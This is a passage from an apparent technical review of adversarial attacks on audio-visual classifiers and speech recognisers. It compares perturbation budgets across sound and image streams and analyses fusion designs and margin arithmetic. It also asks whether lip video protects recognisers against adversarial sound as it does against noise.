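That difficulty also affects comparisons between sound and images, even when the budgets are the same number. The classifier of Li, Ma and colleagues receives the sound of an AudioSet clip as 400 time steps of 64 frequency bands, or 25,600 values. A video input of 16 colour frames, each 112 by 112 pixels, for example, has 602,112 values. Spread evenly, a Euclidean budget of 0.1 allows a change of about 0.0006 to each sound value but only 0.00013 to each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the pixel change is a thirtieth of one brightness level out of 255.

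Under the maximum norm, the comparison instead favors the attack on the video. Each value may change by up to the same amount, so the video perturbation can have almost five times the Euclidean length of the sound perturbation. Changing the norm could by itself change which stream looks weaker.

The values also measure different things, and there is no fixed rate for converting a change in one into a change in another. A waveform sample records air pressure at one instant. Changing it by 0.01 may be inaudible during loud music and obvious in a quiet room. A spectrogram value usually records the logarithm of the energy in one frequency band over a short time, so a fixed change multiplies the energy by the same factor however loud the original is. If the logarithms are natural, the budget of 0.8 that Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed for sound is about 3.5 decibels. A pixel records brightness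 or colour at one point, and a change there is easier to see against a plain wall than in foliage.

The time windows of a spectrogram normally overlap, so neighbouring values depend on some of the same audio samples. An attacker who edits the values freely may create a pattern that no actual sound could produce. Such an attack tests the classifier, but it may be stronger than any attack possible through a loudspeaker or an edited sound file.

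Rescaling the inputs also rescales τ in the formula above. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the image stream's τ becomes 255 times smaller, although the classifier's decisions are unchanged. Sensitivity in this sense therefore depends partly on the choice of units. Yang, Wei and colleagues found that sound is the more sensitive stream with their input scaling, but this might not hold for perturbations that people find equally noticeable.

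### Which part of the sound is weakest?

Attacks on different parts of the sound are easier to compare because their sizes are measured in the same units. Li, Ma and colleagues attacked a sound-only AudioSet model with universal perturbations confined to part of the spectrogram. They measured mean average precision under Euclidean perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.3. Without an attack, the model scored 0.392.

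| Bands attacked | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20 | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| Middle 20 | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| Highest 24 | 0.266 | 0.121 |
| All 64 | 0.262 | 0.104 |

Low-frequency perturbations did the most damage at both budgets. Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that the low bands contribute most to the model's performance but that its features there are not robust. This is the reliance rule applied within a single stream. Perturbing the first half of the clip gave almost the same scores as perturbing the second half, so timing mattered little.

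The full-band attack in the last row of the table was clearly weaker than the attack on the lowest 20 bands. A perturbation of all 64 bands can leave the other 44 unchanged, so the best full-band attack must be at least as strong as the best attack on the lowest 20. The optimisation therefore had not found the best full-band perturbation. It may also have fallen short by different amounts in different bands, so the order of the bands is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them. Under the maximum norm, the differences between bands largely disappeared.

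Mel bands are also narrower at low frequencies than at high ones. If the features extend to 8,000 Hz, the lowest 20 bands cover less than 1,000 Hz and the highest 24 cover more than 5,000 Hz. The result comes from a model that receives low frequencies in fine detail, and a model that works directly on the waveform could behave differently.

The kind of sound matters at least as much as the band. At the smaller budget, the model's average precision fell from 86.5% to 0.2% for change ringing (a style of bell-ringing), but only from 76.5% to 60.5% for speech. The group's two papers give conflicting evidence on why. In 2022, Li, Qu and colleagues reported that simple waveforms such as sirens and bells were more robust than complex ones such as traffic, but in the 2020 results, average precision for civil defence sirens fell from 85.1% to 4.3%. An average over hundreds of classes can hide the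 fact that the sound is very easy to attack in some classes but not in others.

### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing the two streams requires testing a range of attack budgets, because a single budget can mislead even within one stream. In *SoundBreak*, raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.7 barely changed the success rate, while raising it further to 1.0 added more than 20 points. Yang, Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against attack size for each stream, and the sound curve was lower for ordinary training and for three methods intended to improve robustness. But both curves measure attack size by Euclidean length, so the units are still a problem.

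Tests with people could supply a common scale. Experimenters would find the perturbation size that listeners notice half the time in the sound, and the size that viewers notice half the time in the images. They would then divide each budget by its threshold. If the sound curve were still lower, sound would be the weaker point for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. The scale would not matter to an attacker who needs to fool only software.

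Chen and Ghadiyaram ran the listening half of such a test for their spoken messages. Sixteen people rated 30 videos with the added voice at seven volumes, and the researchers compared the ratings with the attack's success against Qwen2.5-Omni on WorldSense. With the voice muted, the model chose the attacker's answer 18.3% of the time.

| Volume setting | Ratings that noticed the voice | Ratings that understood every word | Attack success |
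|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

The main comparison between speech and on-screen text used the loudest of these settings, where everyone heard the voice. At the quietest setting, where participants missed the voice in most ratings, the attack gained less than four points. The participants judged only the speech, so there is no matching curve for text too small or faint to notice.

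## Why can a corrupted stream override a clean one?

When a false soundtrack makes a classifier mislabel a barking dog, the image still shows the dog, but the false audio outweighs that evidence. Even a classifier that only adds and multiplies can fail this way, and its arithmetic shows how much clean evidence an attacker must overcome.

### Two margins and one sum

Take a classifier with two classes, "dog" and "siren", and a clip of a dog. The classifier multiplies every sound sample and every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "dog" and a negative one means "siren". The total is the margin M, and it has a sound part and an image part:

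The total is M = mₐ + mᵥ, where mₐ = Σ wᵢaᵢ is a sum over the sound samples and mᵥ is the same kind of sum over the pixels.

Suppose an attacker may change each sound sample by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to move every sample against the sign of its weight, which lowers that sample's contribution by ε|wᵢ|. The margin becomes

M′ = mₐ + mᵥ − ε Σ|wᵢ|.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds this perturbation exactly, because the gradient is made up of the weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25.

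Here is the formula with invented numbers. The sound margin is 1 and the image margin is 3, so the total is 4. The clip has one second of sound at 16,000 samples per second, the average absolute weight is 0.05, and ε is 0.01. The absolute weights add up to 800, so the attacker can shift the total by 800 × 0.01 = 8. The sound margin falls to −7 while the image margin stays at 3, so the total falls to −4 and the classifier outputs "siren".

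A tiny change can move the sound's contribution to the classifier from 1 to −7 because the contributions of ordinary sound samples mostly cancel. Samples with an average size of 0.1 would contribute 80 if every one had the same sign as its weight, but here they contribute only 1. The perturbation is a tenth as large as the sound, but its contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to −8.

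The example also reproduces the pattern in Tian and Xu's results. A sound-only classifier with the same weights fails once ε passes 1/800, or 0.00125. The fused classifier fails once ε passes 4/800, or 0.005, which is four times the attack budget. Between these two values, the clean image keeps the fused classifier correct. Above 0.005, the fused classifier is wrong, while an image-only classifier with a margin of 3 is still right.

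Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, derived the same loss of margin for two inputs that partly duplicate each other. In their linear model, both inputs contain a shared quantity whose total weight should be β. The model can take it from either input, with weights g₁ and g₂. Any weights that satisfy g₁ + g₂ = β give no errors on clean data, so clean data alone can't determine the split.

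The split determines how much an attack on one copy can shift the output. Suppose β is 10 and the model divides it 9 to 1. An error of 0.1 in the copy with the larger weight shifts the output by 0.9, while the same error in the other copy shifts it by 0.1. With an equal split, either error shifts the output by 0.5. One copy always has at least half of the weight, so redundancy can at most halve an attacker's influence over the shared information. Kim and Ghosh note that a standard least-squares fit produces the equal split, so a lopsided one is not inevitable.

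Much of this argument still applies to deep networks whose last layer is linear. In Tian and Xu's concatenation classifier, the difference between the correct class's score and any other class's score is still the sum of a sound term, an image term and a constant. An attack on the sound doesn't change the image term, however complicated the encoders are. The encoders determine how far an attacker can move the sound term. This classifier keeps only the largest value that each sound feature reaches during the six-second clip, which probably helps the attacker because raising a feature at one moment can raise its value for the whole clip.

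Researchers disagree about whether the weights of a linear approximation predict that movement well. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that a linear approximation matched a digit classifier's actual scores very closely when perturbations were small. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made up of many linear pieces and found that an FGSM perturbation crossed more pieces than a random one. It concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples rests on a false assumption. Both findings can be true if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. The linear formula is therefore best treated as a guide to small perturbations, and the damage from larger ones has to be measured.

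### Averaging the predictions doesn't solve it

Late fusion seems to offer a way out. If a classifier averages two sets of probabilities instead of adding scores, neither stream can give any class more than 1. Call the correct class y, a wrong class k, and the probabilities from sound and images pₐ and pᵥ. The average favours the wrong class when

pₐ(k) − pₐ(y) > pᵥ(y) − pᵥ(k).

The attacker has to make the sound classifier favor the wrong class by a wider margin than the image classifier favors the right one. Suppose the image classifier correctly gives "dog" 0.90 and "siren" 0.04, and the attacker gets the sound classifier to give "dog" 0.02 and "siren" 0.95. Averaging the two classifiers' scores gives 0.46 for "dog" and 0.495 for "siren", so the combined model outputs "siren".

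If the attacker can push pₐ(k) to 1, the wrong class's average probability is at least one half and the correct class's is at most one half. The correct class can then at best tie, and only if the clean stream gives it a probability of exactly 1.

This argument assumes that the attacker fully controls one stream's output. An attacker limited to small perturbations may not have that control, and a confident image classifier can then determine the combined prediction. But for undefended networks, the assumption can be nearly true. When Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to fool a digit classifier, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

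Unequal weights make the model less vulnerable to attacks on one stream but more vulnerable to attacks on the other. If the images count for 0.7 of the average and the sound for 0.3, no attack on the sound can overturn an image classifier's lead of more than 0.43 for the correct class. But an attacker who alters the images needs a lead of only about 0.43 for a wrong class to defeat even a perfectly confident sound classifier. Multiplying the probabilities is riskier than averaging them, because one stream can rule out the correct class by giving it a probability near zero.

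Giving more weight to the more confident stream can also help an attacker, who can raise the corrupted stream's confidence. Even without an attacker, one stream's confident error can decide the answer. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (2025) counts such cases in a system that uses GPT-5-nano to judge text, sound and images separately and weights each judgement by the model's reported confidence. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes the same danger in a classifier when corrupted sound produces a confident error even though the video clearly shows the right class.

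Averaging can fail even with three streams, where two clean ones could outweigh a false one. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested a version of their cooking classifier that averaged frames, motion and sound. It named 27.6% of actions correctly on clean clips and 0.0% when they attacked only the sound. Had it averaged probabilities, it would have stayed right wherever the two clean streams' leads for the correct class added up to more than 1. The score of zero therefore suggests that it averaged features or scores with no upper limit, or that its clean streams gave weak evidence. Averaging also failed to protect their object detector, which used a camera and two depth inputs. Its average precision was at least 77% for every category on clean data and at most 15.2% with any one input attacked.

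### What the existence theorem proves

For each clip, Li, Qu and colleagues define a threshold for each stream, which is the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction made from that stream alone. Their theorem states that for at least one clip, an attack on one stream, no larger than that stream's threshold, makes the fused network give the wrong label. This does not prove that fusion fails in general.

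The proof uses two classes and a linear last layer, which adds the scores from the sound and the image. The correct label is negative. The sound gives a correct score of −s, and the image gives a wrong, positive score of t. If s is smaller than t, the fused network is wrong before anyone attacks it. Otherwise, the attacker raises the sound score continuously from −s towards zero. When it reaches −t/2, the total is −t/2 + t = t/2, which is positive, so the fused network is wrong even though the sound alone would still give the right answer.

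With s = 3 and t = 2, for example, the attacker must raise the sound score by 3 to change the prediction from sound alone, but by just over 1 to change the fused prediction. Adding the image therefore makes the classifier easier to attack on this clip.

The proof is valid but covers only a narrow case. The unaltered image already pointed to the wrong class, so the proof does not show false sound overriding correct visual evidence. When s is smaller than t, there is also no correct prediction for an attack to change. The theorem states only that such a clip exists, so a single one among AudioSet's 20,126 test clips would satisfy it. It does not show how often single-stream attacks succeed.

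By the same algebra, the attack is harder when the image is right. If the image score is −2 instead of 2, the attacker must raise the sound score by 5 to change the fused prediction, compared with 3 for the sound alone. In this model, a clean stream makes the attack harder whenever it supports the correct class and easier whenever it supports the wrong one. Fused networks can still fail on clips where both streams agree, as in the "dog" example, but only if the attacker's budget is large enough to overcome both margins.

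### Where the streams meet

Experiments suggest that the fusion design affects how much a clean stream helps. In 2020, Li, Ma and colleagues compared the mean average precision of four designs on AudioSet, leaving the images clean and adding a universal perturbation with a Euclidean budget of 0.3 to the sound. Their early-fusion design joins image features to the spectrogram. The two middle-fusion designs join the streams, one before and one after a pair of transformer blocks. Late fusion combines the predictions of two full networks.

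| Design | Clean | Sound attacked | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.41 | 0.07 | 83% |
| Middle fusion 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 54% |
| Middle fusion 2 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 52% |
| Late fusion | 0.44 | 0.27 | 39% |

The loss is smaller when the streams are combined later. A plausible reason is that, in early fusion, all later layers process corrupted sound and clean image features together, so the attack can change what the network extracts from the images. In late fusion, the image network finishes its prediction before the sound can affect it.

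Early fusion does so badly that the clean images appear not to help. The sound-only model scored 0.077 even under the most damaging attack of the same size. The comparison with an image-only model is missing.

Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the trend to the depth of fusion, but late fusion also uses the most parameters and early fusion the fewest, so part of the trend may come from network size. The type of sound encoder matters too. In the same paper, a sound-only ResNet fell from 0.352 to 0.214 at the same budget, a loss of 39%, which is the same proportion as for late fusion. Li, Ma and colleagues suspect that the ResNet's structure may hide useful gradients from the attacker, in which case the network was harder to attack by this method but not necessarily more robust. Isolating the effect of fusion depth would require networks of equal size with the same encoders.

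Tian and Xu instead kept the encoders fixed and varied the operation that joins their features, fₐ for sound and fᵥ for the image. They used FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, apparently at the 0.06 budget. The table gives accuracy in percent, where σ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1, α is a learned layer, and square brackets join lists end to end.

| Operation | Formula | Clean | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
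|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | fₐ + fᵥ | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
| Concatenation | [fₐ ; fᵥ] | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| FiLM | α(fₐ)·fᵥ + fₐ | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |
| Gated sum | σ(fₐ)·fᵥ + σ(fᵥ)·fₐ | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
| Gated concatenation | [σ(fₐ)·fᵥ ; σ(fᵥ)·fₐ] | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |

Multiplying the features gives a false sound another way to affect the decision. The sound encoder never outputs negative values, so in the gated designs σ(fₐ) stays between 0.5 and 1, and a false sound can at most halve or double a clean image feature. In FiLM, α(fₐ) can become negative, so a false sound can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the streams during fusion might weaken the model under joint attacks.

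Their figures better fit a slightly different explanation, that merging the streams before the last layer makes a model weaker. The plain sum involves no multiplication, yet it does much worse under the sound attack than gated concatenation, which does involve multiplication. The three weaker designs all merge the streams into one list of 512 values, while the two stronger ones keep two lists. A last layer that receives two lists can learn separate weights for sound and image, but after a sum it has to apply the same weights to both. Keeping the lists separate also doubles the number of weights in that layer, so this comparison doesn't fully control for size either.

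With only 104 test clips, small differences between designs mean little. Under the sound attack, concatenation got 54 clips right and the plain sum got 37, a substantial gap. Gated and plain concatenation differed by only seven clips under that attack and by two under the joint attack. When Tian and Xu attacked the image, all five designs were within six clips of one another.

### Training can leave the clean stream weak

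In the cases so far, the clean stream supplied good evidence but was still overridden. In a fused network, the clean stream's evidence may be poor to begin with, because training both encoders together can leave one of them poorly developed.

A corrupted stream can override a clean one because the clean stream's encoder can stop receiving a strong training signal before it has learned much. With a linear last layer, the signal that reaches the sound encoder for each class is proportional to p − t, where p is the fused probability of that class and t is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the images raise the correct class's probability from 0.5 to 0.99, |p − t| falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the signal for that class shrinks fiftyfold even if the sound encoder has learned almost nothing.

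*Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers* (2021) makes this argument. It reports that when the video encoders of jointly trained networks were tested separately, their accuracy was no higher than 40%, even on the examples used for training.

Chance can decide which stream a jointly trained model learns poorly. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved that jointly trained streams compete in a simplified late-fusion network with one-layer encoders. Only the encoders whose random starting weights happen to match their stream's features better learn good features. A network trained on either stream alone learns that stream's features well. In an experiment with product images and text, both encoders from a jointly trained network, tested separately, did worse than encoders trained alone. For some product classes, the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero.

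The proof covers a very simple network, but later experiments are consistent with it. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) pretrained a sound encoder and an image encoder for different lengths of time, giving 25 starting points for joint training. Some of these favoured sound so strongly that it was set to suppress the images from the start. In *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026), colour and depth images were about equally informative to three detectors when used separately, but one type suppressed the other in joint training. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) cites reports of similar behaviour across many fusion methods. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites theoretical work in which learning from one stream early in training leaves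 a lasting preference that adjusting the gradients can't fully correct.

This adds a second reason why fused classifiers fail the untouched-stream comparison. A fused classifier's image encoder may never have had to learn as much from the images as the encoder in the image-only classifier it is compared with, which had only images to learn from.

In the Kinetics-Sounds experiments of Yang, Wei and colleagues, attacking the sound lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 53 points, and removing the sound lowered it by 41. Most of the loss therefore occurred because the classifier could do little with images alone. The other 12 points were lost because the attack pushed the decision the wrong way. The split between these two causes is approximate, since a classifier trained on both streams may also handle an empty one badly.

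With CRMT, their more balanced training method, the accuracy lost when sound was missing shrank to 17 points, but the further loss from false sound grew to 26. In both classifiers, the attack removed about half of the accuracy that remained without sound. The clean images contributed more after the better training, but the false sound still outweighed them.

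## Does lip reading help against adversarial sound as it helps against noise?

Adding a second stream has worked best in speech recognition. In heavy noise, an audio-visual speech recogniser, which transcribes speech from the sound and the speaker's lip movements, can make a small fraction of the errors a sound-only recogniser makes. An adversarial perturbation is also unwanted sound added to speech, so we might expect lip reading to help against it too.

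### From sound and lips to words

AV-HuBERT, from Meta, is a typical audio-visual speech recogniser. Software first finds the speaker's face and cuts out the mouth, usually as a 96-by-96-pixel square, 25 times a second. One network turns each mouth image into features, another does the same for the matching slice of sound, and a transformer with 24 blocks processes the two together, an approach called middle fusion. A decoder then writes the sentence piece by piece, basing each piece on the transformer's output and what it has already written.

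Newer systems are built from larger existing models. Llama-AVSR passes lip features from AV-HuBERT and sound features from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to the language model Llama, which writes the transcript. Whisper-Flamingo keeps Whisper's decoder and adds layers that feed it lip features. In all of these systems, each word depends on the sound, the lips and the words before it, so one wrong word can cause errors in the words that follow.

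The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% because a recogniser may insert any number of extra words.

### What the lips add in noise

Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022), in *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, used LRS3, a collection of TED talks, to measure how much lip reading helps against noise. Their sound-only model was AV-HuBERT with zeros in place of the lip features. Noise levels are signal-to-noise ratios. At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal energy, at −10 dB the noise has ten times the energy of the speech, and at 10 dB it has a tenth. Babble is a mixture of 30 voices. The figures are word error rates in per cent.

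| Noise | Input | −10 dB | −5 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babble | Sound only | 97.5 | 62.3 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| | Sound and lips | 34.9 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| One other voice | Sound only | 81.7 | 56.2 | 37.3 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| | Sound and lips | 11.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Music and natural sounds | Sound only | 38.7 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| | Sound and lips | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

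Lip reading barely lowers the error rate on clean recordings (1.4% with it, 1.6% without). It helps more as the noise gets louder, and most when the noise is another person talking.

Lip reading has continued to help in noise as recognisers have improved. In *M2S-AVSR*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) report an error rate of 2.1% for their audio-visual recogniser in babble at 0 dB, against 11.1% for a sound-only Whisper model fine-tuned on the same amount of speech. Qwen3-ASR, a sound-only recogniser trained on some 40 million hours of recordings, still made 15.4% errors in the same noise, although Su and colleagues did not fine-tune it on the talks. In *DoubleHelix* (Cheng, Tan and Zhu, 2026), another audio-visual recogniser had an error rate of 0.68% on clean sound, 3.8% at 0 dB and 11.6% at −5 dB, compared with 17.0% for Llama-AVSR at −5 dB.

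TED speakers articulate well and face the camera. For *LRS-VoxMM* (2026), Kwak, Choi and colleagues collected real conversations from YouTube and found that lip reading helped less in plain noise than it does with TED talks. At −5 to 0 dB, Llama-AVSR's error rate on the test set was 15.9% with sound alone and 14.4% with sound and lips. When the researchers also added echo and cut off the high frequencies, the rates were 64.4% and 36.6%.

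### What remains if the sound is lost

To compare against the unattacked stream, we need the error rate from lip reading alone. This rate shows how accurate a recogniser could still be if an attacker made the sound useless.

Lip reading is ambiguous because several speech sounds can share one mouth shape, called a viseme. P, b and m, for example, all close the lips. A table of 22 visemes in *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) also puts d, t and n in one class. By that table, "bad", "bat", "ban", "pad", "pat", "pan", "mad", "mat" and "man" all look the same, so a model needs the sound or the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

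In *AVSRBench* (2026), the same two researchers tested three recognisers on lip reading alone. The table gives the recognisers' word error rates, alongside Kwak and colleagues' test-set figures for conversation.

| Material, lips only | Auto-AVSR | AV-HuBERT | Llama-AVSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks (LRS3) | 19.1 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| Sentences read by professional lipspeakers | 26.2 | 38.8 | 43.9 |
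| The same kind of sentences, read by volunteers | 46.6 | 64.4 | 89.5 |
| Conversation (LRS-VoxMM) | 55.2 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| Six-word commands (GRID) | 66.5 | 83.8 | 116.4 |

The best lip-reading systems now have word error rates below 17% on LRS3. *Phoneme-Level Visual Speech Recognition via Point-Visual Fusion and Language Model Reconstruction* (2025) reports that one system needed 90,000 hours of training data to reach 17.0%. *From Hype to Insight* (2025) finds that most systems with comparable training have error rates between 24% and 28%. So even on clear, well-lit talks, a recogniser that lost its sound would usually get between one word in six and one in four wrong, and in conversation it would get most words wrong.

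Some of this skill is also guesswork. Jain and Harte tested the recognisers on 2,189 isolated words for which human lip-reading results were available. People got 17% of the words right on average, and the best recogniser got 35%. A program given no video, only the first three speech sounds of each word, got 41% right by picking a likely word from its training text. The recognisers' errors were also more closely related to how rare a word was in training than to how hard it was to see. A recogniser of this kind will be unreliable on names, numbers and unexpected words, which are often the words an attacker would want to change.

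Even ordinary noise can make a recogniser less accurate with sound and lip video together than with the untouched video alone. In babble at −10 dB, AV-HuBERT has an error rate of 34.9% with sound and lips, compared with 28.7% with lips alone. *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation* (2026) reports the same pattern for another recogniser in babble below −3 dB.

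With music and natural sounds as noise at −10 dB, AV-HuBERT has an error rate of 38.7% from sound alone, about 28.7% from lips alone and only 9.7% from both. If the two streams failed independently and the model always picked the right one, we would expect roughly 11% (0.387 × 0.287). The model does at least that well, so it must be combining partial evidence from both streams, not merely switching from bad sound to good lips. For example, the lips may narrow a word down to "bat", "mat" or "pat", and the remaining sound may decide between them. This works because noise leaves some true evidence in the sound, whereas an attack may leave none or replace it with false evidence.

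### Reasons to expect the benefit to carry over

A recogniser has to learn to use lips, and it can do so by training on noisy speech. Shi and colleagues point out that a model trained on clean speech may rely too heavily on sound because words are easier to recognise from sound than from lips. They tested this with a smaller AV-HuBERT and 30 hours of transcribed speech. Adding noise to both stages of training cut the fused model's average error in noise from 28.2% to 10.3%, while the sound-only model's fell only from 46.3% to 33.3%. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from better use of the lips. *Candor-LR* (2026), a study of recorded conversations, also concludes that a model learns to rely on visual features through exposure to noise.

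A test on individual pieces of words also suggests that a trained recogniser can use lips to override bad sound. *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) compared each prediction made from sound and lips with the prediction from sound alone. As the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 0 to −15 dB, the two diverged further, and many pairs ended up with almost nothing in common. Where they diverged most, the sound-only predictions were usually wrong, while the error rate of predictions that also used lips stayed fairly steady.

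The best evidence that lip reading's benefit carries over from noise to adversarial sound is the competing-voice result in Shi and colleagues' table. Unlike static, a second speaker's clear, fluent speech supports the wrong words, much as adversarial sound does. When the two voices are equally loud, the sound-only model gets more than a third of the words wrong, but with lip video the error rate is 2.9%. The lips show which voice belongs to the face, and the model follows that voice. This case still differs from an attack because the right voice remains in the recording, where the model can find it, and nobody has tuned the wrong voice to exploit the model's weaknesses. The model had also been trained on competing voices.

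An attacker without access to the recogniser may achieve little more than noise would. *SoundBreak* found that speech recognisers reacted mainly to the size of its perturbations and hardly to their adversarial structure. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) had reached a similar result with sound-only recognisers. Perturbations made for one network almost never worked on another, even when the second was a copy trained separately on the same data with the same settings and random seed. Lip reading should help against such perturbations about as much as it helps against noise. But the 2020 result no longer holds in general, since *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) describes later attacks on speech recognisers as highly transferable, and a white-box attacker, who has full access to the recogniser, doesn't need perturbations that transfer.

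### What would tell the model to stop trusting the sound?

The main objection is that training teaches the model to rely almost entirely on the sound when interference is as faint as an adversarial perturbation. A perturbation 30 dB below the speech has a thousandth of its energy. Babble 10 dB below the speech has a hundred times the perturbation's energy, yet it raises AV-HuBERT's error rate only to 2.0% with lip video and 2.6% without it. Shi and colleagues trained the model with noise at 0 dB, which has as much energy as the speech and a thousand times as much as the perturbation.

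Recognisers appear to make little use of the lips when the sound seems good. In *AVSRBench*, Jain and Harte used recordings of people filmed from the front and the side at the same time. Switching from the front view to the side view raised Auto-AVSR's error rate from 64.9% to 92.5% when it had only the video, but from 11.6% to just 11.9% when it also had clean sound. Sound alone gave 14.0%, so the video still helped somewhat, but losing most of the lip information made little difference.

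Some recent designs contain an explicit switch, and the details matter. The one in DoubleHelix computes a damage score d, between 0 and 1, from the sound features alone. It then repairs the sound features with help from the lips, using the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(d − 0.5))).

In babble at −5 dB, Cheng and colleagues put d at about 0.85, which makes w about 0.85 too. If d is 0.1, w is only 0.12. Whether adversarial sound would raise d is unknown. A crude attack might scramble the features enough to look like damage, but an adaptive attacker would keep d low whenever that helped. The switch contributes little even in noise. Removing it raises the error rate at −5 dB from 11.6% to about 12.5%, whether the model then always repairs the sound or never does.

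The recogniser of Su and colleagues could use less lip information when the sound is under attack. It treats Whisper's sound features as the stable basis and regulates how much lip information to add. One of its two gates measures the distance D between the sound and lip features over a few neighbouring moments and takes the value 1/(1 + D), so less lip information gets through when the streams disagree. That is sensible if the usual cause of disagreement is a hidden mouth or a delayed picture, but if the cause is false sound, the gate holds back the correct stream. The model learns how much weight to give this gate, and nobody has measured what the gate does under attack.

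A third design shows most clearly how false sound differs from poor sound. *Read My Lips* (Razlighi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) restores damaged speech by producing several versions and scoring the transcript y of each against the evidence. The sound's score is

log p(y | the recording) − log p(y | silence),

or how much more probable the recording makes that transcript than silence would. The lips have a matching score, and the system adds the two. Heavy babble makes no transcript much more probable than silence does, so every sound score is near 0 and the lips decide. In one example with babble at −20 dB, the system correctly ignored the sound.

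Suppose an attacker alters the sound to favour a false sentence (the numbers here are invented). With silence as input, the model gives both the true and the false sentence a log probability of −20. With the attacked recording, it gives the false one −1 and the true one −40. Subtracting the silence values gives sound scores of +19 and −20, so the lips would have to favour the true sentence by more than 39 for it to win. The attacker can raise the false sentence's score only to +20, because no log probability can exceed 0, but can lower the true sentence's score without limit. Under any rule that multiplies probabilities, one stream can rule out the right answer in this way. Razlighi and colleagues designed the scores for missing and noisy speech, where they work well, and did not test them on adversarial sound.

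The attacker can also choose a false sentence that is consistent with the speaker's lip movements. "Bat" and "man" look the same on the lips, so an attack that changes one to the other only has to overcome the sound. Changing "bat" to "fat" also requires overcoming the visual evidence, because f brings the lower lip to the teeth. Lip reading may therefore protect some words far better than others, a difference that an average error rate would not show.

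Joining the streams later would limit how much false sound affects lip reading, and late fusion lost the least performance in the AudioSet experiments described earlier. But it can make speech recognition less accurate. *Audio-Visual Speech Recognition With A Hybrid CTC/Attention Architecture* (2018) reports an error rate on BBC television clips of 8.3% from sound alone, 7.0% with early fusion and 8.5% with late fusion, possibly because late fusion can't directly model how sound and lip movements relate. A recogniser needs to model that relationship to pick one voice out of a mixture, but doing so also lets the sound affect how it reads the lips.

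### The experiment that would decide it

Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which is to perturb only the sound input of an audio-visual recogniser and compare it with a sound-only recogniser under the same attack. The attacks on audio-visual recognisers published in 2019 altered both sound and image, and Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2021) added another attack in *DARE*. The closest work is *Push-Pull* (2022), which describes sound-only, image-only and joint attacks on active speaker detection. That task is to decide whether a visible person is talking, so it can't show whether seeing the lips helps a model recognise the words when the sound is attacked.

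The test would be simple to build. *Pay Attention to CTC* (2026) describes a recogniser that accepts sound, lip video or both with the same parameters, so differences in network size and training would not affect the comparison. The attacker would run PGD on the waveform for many steps, with perturbations ranging from 40 dB below the speech to equal energy. The attacker would need to compute a separate perturbation for each version of the recogniser, because reusing the sound-only one would make the fused version look safer than it is.

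Each attack also needs a control with the same energy. The attacker's own perturbation played backwards is a better control than white noise. It has the same energy and overall mix of frequencies but no longer lines up with the speech, so any extra damage from the forward version comes from the attacker's targeting rather than from loudness. White noise would be a poor choice because the type of noise matters so much. At 0 dB, AV-HuBERT's sound-only error rate is 5.7% in music and natural sounds but 37.3% with another voice.

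Suppose the recogniser has an error rate of 2% on clean sound and 25% from lips alone, and an attack raises the sound-only version's error rate to 100%. If the fused version's error rate stays at 10%, the lips protect it and even help it recover some information from the sound. At 60%, the lips help, but the recogniser would make fewer errors if it ignored the sound. At 100%, the lips don't help. The control, the backwards perturbation, shows whether lips help against the attack as they do against noise. In babble at 0 dB, lips remove 63% of AV-HuBERT's errors. If they remove a similar share under the backwards perturbation but only 10% under the forward one, robustness to noise has not carried over to the attack.

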